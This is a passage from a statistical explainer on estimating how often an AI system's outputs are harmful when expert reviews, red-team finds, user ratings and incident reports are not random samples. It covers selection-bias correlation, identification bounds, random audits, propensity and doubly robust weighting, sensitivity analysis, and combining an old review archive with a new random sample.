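where σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes, √(p(1 − p)), and ρ is the correlation, across the whole pool, between being harmful and being in the reviewed set. The formula is pure algebra and holds for any set of reviews, random or not. Under uniform sampling, ρ averages zero and its typical size is 1/√(N − 1), or 0.001 in the example pool. Random sampling keeps ρ smaller in larger pools, but human choice has no such effect. If ρ stays fixed as the pool grows, the error becomes larger and larger compared with that of a random sample of the same size.

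Meng compared a large survey taken before the 2016 US presidential election with the result, and estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for saying one would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

The next table applies the formula to plain averages from the example pool, assuming experts are twice as likely to pick a harmful output as a harmless one. The estimate averages 0.2% in every row.

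| Reviews | Correlation ρ | Standard error the developer would report (percentage points) | Random reviews with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0014 | 0.10 | 500 |
| 20,000 | 0.0045 | 0.032 | 900 |
| 200,000 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 1,000 |

With 2,000 reviews, a correlation only slightly larger than the 0.001 that arises by chance in a random sample is enough to double the estimate. With 200,000 reviews, the reported 95% interval runs from about 0.18% to 0.22% and excludes the true rate. Reviewing half the pool this way would still give an estimate no more accurate than one from 1,000 random reviews.

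In *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”*, Meng extends the analysis to weighted estimates. The expected error depends on the covariance between the outcome and the product of each prompt's weight and its true chance of review, πᵢ. Weights proportional to 1/πᵢ make that product constant, which removes the expected error. Weights based only on classifier scores leave an expected error whenever harm affects the chance of review among prompts with the same score.

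The reviews alone can't determine ρ, because they contain no outcomes for unreviewed prompts. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) estimates ρ for surveys by comparing them with outside benchmark data, and warns that both the surveys and the benchmarks may contain measurement errors. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to a similar analysis, objects that the calculated correlation also reflects errors unrelated to sampling, so it can change even when selection hasn't. In harm reviews, a rise in false positives would look like selection that favored harmful outputs more strongly.

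### Why unreviewable prompts rule out an unbiased estimate

*Use of nonprobability samples for official statistics* defines a probability sample as one in which every unit has a positive chance of inclusion. If any unit has no chance of inclusion, no estimator can be unbiased for every possible set of labels.

If prompt k has no chance of review, no estimator calculated from the reviews and scores can be unbiased for every pool. Suppose two pools are identical, including their scores, except that the output to prompt k is harmless in one and harmful in the other. Their true rates differ by 1/N. Since reviewers never see the output to prompt k, every possible set of reviews has the same probability in both pools. The estimator therefore has the same average in both, so it is biased in at least one.

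The same argument gives a minimum size for the worst bias. Two pools of N prompts can be identical except that the M prompts with no chance of review all have harmless outputs in one pool and harmful outputs in the other. The true rates differ by M/N, but the estimator has the same average for both pools, so the size of its bias is at least M/(2N) for at least one of them. If experts never review the low band, this minimum is 45 percentage points.

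Meng describes the alternative as redefining the population. A developer could report a rate of 0.86% for the high and middle bands only, and state that these bands contain a tenth of the pool.

### Bounds and audit samples

Even without an unbiased estimate, the developer can calculate the lowest and highest rates consistent with the reviews. Suppose moderators correctly review every output in the high and middle bands and none in the low band, and find 860 harmful outputs. The rate is then between 0.086%, if the whole low band is harmless, and 90.086%, if all of it is harmful. The interval is as wide as the unreviewed share of the pool, and further review above the cut-off cannot narrow it.

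*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) uses the same method on a population of six values between 0 and 1. The three observed values are 0.1, 0 and 0.2. Setting the other three to 0 and then to 1 gives lower and upper bounds of 0.05 and 0.55 on the population mean.

Ruling out a harmful rate of 90% in the low band requires either an assumption or some reviews, even though nobody expects a rate that high. A small random audit of the low band greatly narrows the bounds. The last column of the table adds the 95% upper bound from an audit that finds no harmful outputs to the known 0.086%.

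| Random low-band reviews | Chance of finding no harm | Upper limit if none is found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 90.086% |
| 100 | 98% | 2.74% |
| 300 | 95% | 0.98% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 0.36% |
| 3,000 | 63% | 0.18% |

The lower limit stays at 0.086% in every row. If reviewers check 3,000 outputs from the low band and find none harmful, the band could still contain about 897 harmful outputs, compared with the 140 it actually contains. If they found one, the upper limit would be about 0.23%. The audit must be a random sample of the low band. If experts instead choose 3,000 outputs that look suspicious and find none harmful, the result may be reassuring, but the 95% guarantee doesn't apply.

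Instead of running the audit, one can assume that low-band outputs are harmful no more often than middle-band outputs. The middle-band rate is 0.4%, so under this assumption the pool rate is at most 0.446%. The assumption is plausible for kinds of harm the classifier has learned to recognise, but it could fail for a new jailbreak that makes harmful requests look innocent to the classifier.

Skipped reviews also widen the bounds. Suppose that, under the best split, reviewers skip 59 of the 1,176 low-band outputs because the outputs are too long or too hard to judge. Each represents 765 prompts, so together they could add 4.5 percentage points to the upper limit. Sending them to other reviewers would take little work and narrow the bounds considerably.

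### Modelling which outputs people reviewed

If every prompt had some chance of review, the developer can try to estimate those chances. Elliott and Valliant (2017), in *Inference for Nonprobability Samples*, describe how to do this with a *reference sample*, a random sample from the same population that records the same background facts but doesn't need to include the outcomes.

Suppose half of the prompts in the example pool come from a consumer app and produce 800 harmful outputs, while the other half come from business customers and produce 200. The developer has an archive of 200,000 reviews, of which 180,000 cover business prompts because business logs were easier to open. Reviewers found 32 harmful consumer outputs and 72 harmful business ones, so the archive's harmful share is 0.052%, about half the true rate.

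The developer draws a reference sample of 1,000 prompts from the pool and looks up where each came from. It contains about 500 consumer and 500 business prompts, each representing 1,000. Elliott and Valliant's weight is the reference weight multiplied by the ratio of reference cases to archive cases:

- consumer prompts: 1,000 × 500/20,000 = 25
- business prompts: 1,000 × 500/180,000 = 2.78

The weighted archive then gives 32 × 25 + 72 × 2.78 = 1,000 harmful outputs, the true number. When there are many background facts, a regression estimates these ratios.

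Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, warn against the common shortcut of combining the two samples and treating a case's chance of coming from the archive as its chance of review. In the example, those chances would be 97.6% for consumer prompts and 99.7% for business prompts, so the two weights would be almost equal and a ratio estimate would stay at about 0.052%.

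A developer with scores and background facts for the whole pool doesn't need a reference sample, because it can use a model to compare reviewed and unreviewed prompts directly. Chen, Li and Wu treat this case as hypothetical, since surveys rarely have such complete records. Even with complete records, the method still depends on its other assumptions.

| Assumption | Plausible for harm reviews if | Implausible if |
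|---|---|---|
| Among prompts with the same recorded facts, harm doesn't affect the chance of review | a queue ordered by score, date or product decided what experts saw | experts or users saw the output before deciding to review or report it |
| Every prompt had some chance of review | experts could browse the whole pool | there was a cut-off, some logs were private, or users wanted the harmful answer |
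| One output's review didn't affect another's | experts worked through separate assignments | one harmful find led an expert to search for similar outputs |
| The model describes how the chance of review depends on those facts | the same rule applied throughout | staff or priorities changed and nobody recorded when |

The first assumption matters most, and Elliott and Valliant say that it is impossible to verify in most applications. Adding the full text of the output to the recorded facts would make the assumption more plausible, since experts saw that text when choosing. But the model would then have to learn how experts' choices differed between harmful outputs and similar harmless ones, which is nearly as hard as detecting harm.

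Valliant made a more basic objection in slides for a 2015 seminar of the Washington Statistical Society. Some people would never volunteer for a survey, so a modelled chance of volunteering doesn't describe how often a person would volunteer if the survey were repeated. The same problem applies to an archive that experts built by following their curiosity. The weights may still help, but they don't have the same meaning as probabilities that a sampler actually used.

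Evidence from surveys is discouraging. Elliott and Valliant cite a review of 19 studies that put the same questions to random samples and to online volunteers. Only one study found consistently equivalent results, and weighting generally didn't reduce the differences much.

Red-team finds are harder still because they contain no harmless outputs. Elliott and Valliant give a version of their weights for data that include only positive cases, such as injuries. This version compares those cases with positive cases in the reference sample, so the developer would need a random sample in which reviewers had already identified the harmful outputs. A uniform sample of 2,000 would contain about two harmful outputs.

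### Doubly robust estimation

The developer can also model the outcome, by using the reviews to learn how often outputs with certain recorded facts are harmful. If mᵢ is the predicted chance of harm and π̂ᵢ the modelled chance of review, the *doubly robust* estimator is

(1/N) Σ mᵢ + (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ)/π̂ᵢ,

where the first sum covers the pool and the second the reviewed prompts. This is the difference estimator with modelled probabilities in place of known ones. For fixed mᵢ and π̂ᵢ, its bias is

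(1/N) Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ)(πᵢ/π̂ᵢ − 1).

The bias is an average of products of two errors, one in the selection model and one in the predictions. It disappears if the selection model is right. It also disappears, on average, if the predictions are right among prompts with the same recorded facts. Chen, Li and Wu prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows if either model is correct.

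In the archive example, if the selection model leaves out the product and gives every prompt the same chance of review, the estimate still averages 0.1% as long as the outcome model uses the correct rates of 0.16% for consumer prompts and 0.04% for business prompts. The estimate also averages 0.1% if the selection model is correct but the outcome model predicts a single rate for both products. If both models leave out the product, the estimate again averages 0.052%.

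Chen, Li and Wu tested the doubly robust estimator on simulated populations of 20,000, leaving an important variable out of one model at a time. Weighting alone failed when the selection model was wrong, and prediction alone failed when the outcome model was wrong. The doubly robust estimator did well in both cases, although the usual intervals were too narrow when the selection model was wrong. None of the simulations had both models wrong, and in all of them selection depended only on the recorded variables.

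If experts prefer to review harmful outputs, both models are wrong. In the earlier example of experts choosing freely, the outcome model learns a rate of 9.5% for the high band because that is the rate among reviewed outputs. The selection model gives every prompt in the band the same chance of review. The correction is zero because the predicted rates equal the rates among reviewed outputs, so the estimate is again 0.195%. The estimator gives the developer two chances to model the recorded facts correctly, but both models assume that harm doesn't affect selection once those facts are known. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025), which develops the method further, keeps this assumption.

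### Varying the strength of the preference

*Sensitivity analysis* calculates the rate under a range of assumptions instead of relying on one. Suppose experts are k times as likely to pick a harmful output as a harmless one with the same score. If a share s of the reviewed outputs in a band are harmful, the band's true rate is

s/(k − (k − 1)s),

or roughly s/k for rare harms. In the example with a naive estimate of 0.195%, the rate would be 0.041% for k = 5, 0.100% for k = 2 and 0.372% for k = 0.5. A value below 1 is possible if experts avoid disturbing material. The developer can then report, for example, that the rate is below 0.2% unless experts tended to avoid harmful outputs.

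Statisticians have more general versions. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (2017) finds the weights, among those the analyst considers possible, that give the highest and lowest averages. It narrows the range by assuming outcomes follow a bell curve or a similar shape, which doesn't help with yes-or-no outcomes. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) narrows the range by requiring the weights to agree with known facts about the population, such as response rates and averages. It reports informative bounds for the effect of education on income among volunteers in the UK Biobank health study. But in the example of experts choosing freely, the weighted reviews already match the score bands, so this requirement wouldn't rule out a twofold preference.

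The hard part is choosing a plausible range for k. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* limits the gap between the observed and unobserved averages, and uses the random design to calculate how likely a gap of that size is. That calculation isn't possible when the selection was not recorded. Meng suggests using correlations measured in past elections to form expectations for future ones. A developer who has audited earlier releases with random samples could use past values of k in this way, provided the same kind of staff chose outputs by the same method.

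### User feedback and incident counts

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) applies these ideas to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in chat products. Dissatisfied users are more likely to click, so the ratings make a system look worse than it is.

Suppose 10,000 conversations on one topic produce 350 thumbs-up and 750 thumbs-down. Half the users could have been satisfied, with 7% of satisfied users and 15% of dissatisfied ones clicking. Or 70% could have been satisfied, with click rates of 5% and 25%. Each topic provides two counts but has three unknowns: the share of satisfied users and the two click rates. Collecting more feedback of the same kind therefore would not show which explanation is right.

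Morandi and Viswanathan tested several corrections on public data in which GPT-4 had scored the answers, and simulated which users would click. The true share of satisfactory answers was 62.5%. The raw feedback gave 26.2%, and weighting by each topic's response rate gave 37.9%. Their preferred model adds rough expectations about how often satisfied users click and how much more often dissatisfied users do. It gave 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 37.6% to 72.0%. Its intervals contained the true value in all 50 repeats.

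That success depends on the expectations being about right. The model's expected click rate for satisfied users was about 7%, the middle of the range used in the simulation. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to click, the model corrected for a difference that didn't exist, and its estimate was off by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for simple weighting. The operators' feedback channel shows only the ratio of clicks, though Morandi and Viswanathan say that operators can read the necessary information from it. In the example above, the ratio of clicks is 2.1 to 1, which equals the ratio of click rates only if exactly half the users are satisfied.

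The intervals were typically about 40 percentage points wide, far too wide to estimate a harm rate of 0.1%. Users can also be satisfied because an output is harmful. For example, a user who asks for help with a crime and gets it may well click thumbs-up.

Public incident counts have similar problems and usually lack a denominator. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, notes that reports to the AI Incident Database rise with public attention and that familiar failures may stop attracting coverage. The index also includes the number of accounts Anthropic has banned, which reflects spending on safety tools and counts harms that the bans prevented. A rising count could therefore mean more harm, more attention or better detection.

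*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes calculating bounds that widen with the share of unreported incidents, and collecting deployment data to turn incident counts into rates, but leaves this empirical work to future research. When the unreported share is high, it greatly affects the estimated total. If half of all incidents went unreported, 50 reports would mean 100 incidents, but if 99% went unreported, they would mean 5,000.

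### Combining old reviews with a new random sample

A developer with an archive of unrecorded selection can still use it without modelling how it arose. The developer counts the harmful outputs in the archive, then draws a random sample only from the prompts that nobody has reviewed. If the archive contains H harmful outputs, the estimate is

H/N + (1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum covers the new sample and πᵢ is each prompt's chance of entering it. The archive is fixed before the new draw, so its contribution is exact, and the Horvitz–Thompson proof covers the rest. The estimate is unbiased however experts chose the old outputs. The archived verdicts must be correct, and they must concern the saved outputs in the pool. Red-team finds from elsewhere don't count towards H.

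This method gives a more precise estimate when the earlier reviews favored harmful outputs. Suppose an archive of expert reviews already contained 600 of the 1,000 harmful outputs in the example pool. With 2,000 new reviews chosen uniformly from the rest, the standard error would be 0.045 percentage points, compared with 0.071 without the archive. If harmful outputs had been only twice as likely to be reviewed as others, an archive of 20,000 reviews would contain about 40 of them and reduce the standard error only to 0.069.

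Averaging the two sets of reviews is riskier. Elliott and Valliant describe weights under which each sample contributes in proportion to its size. If the estimate from an archive of 20,000 reviews is 0.2% and the estimate from a new sample of 2,000 under the best split averages 0.1%, the combined estimate averages 0.191%. Meng argues that small, high-quality samples should get far more weight than their size suggests. In this example, the best weight for the archive is about 14%, not 91%, and using it would reduce the error from 0.043 percentage points with the new sample alone to 0.040. But the developer would need to know the archive's bias to find that weight.

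The developer might instead combine the two estimates only if they agree. But a standard test of agreement would miss the archive's bias about half the time, because the difference of 0.1 percentage points is less than twice its standard error.

The archive can also help plan the new sample. It can train the classifier or supply predictions for the difference estimator, because both are fixed before the new draw. It can suggest the rates for Neyman allocation too. If experts preferred harmful outputs equally strongly in every band, all three rates in the archive are roughly double the true ones, but the best split hardly changes because it depends on their ratios. If the preference was stronger in the high band, the new sample will include too many high-band prompts. The estimate will then be less precise but still unbiased, as long as every unreviewed prompt has a known, positive chance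 of selection.
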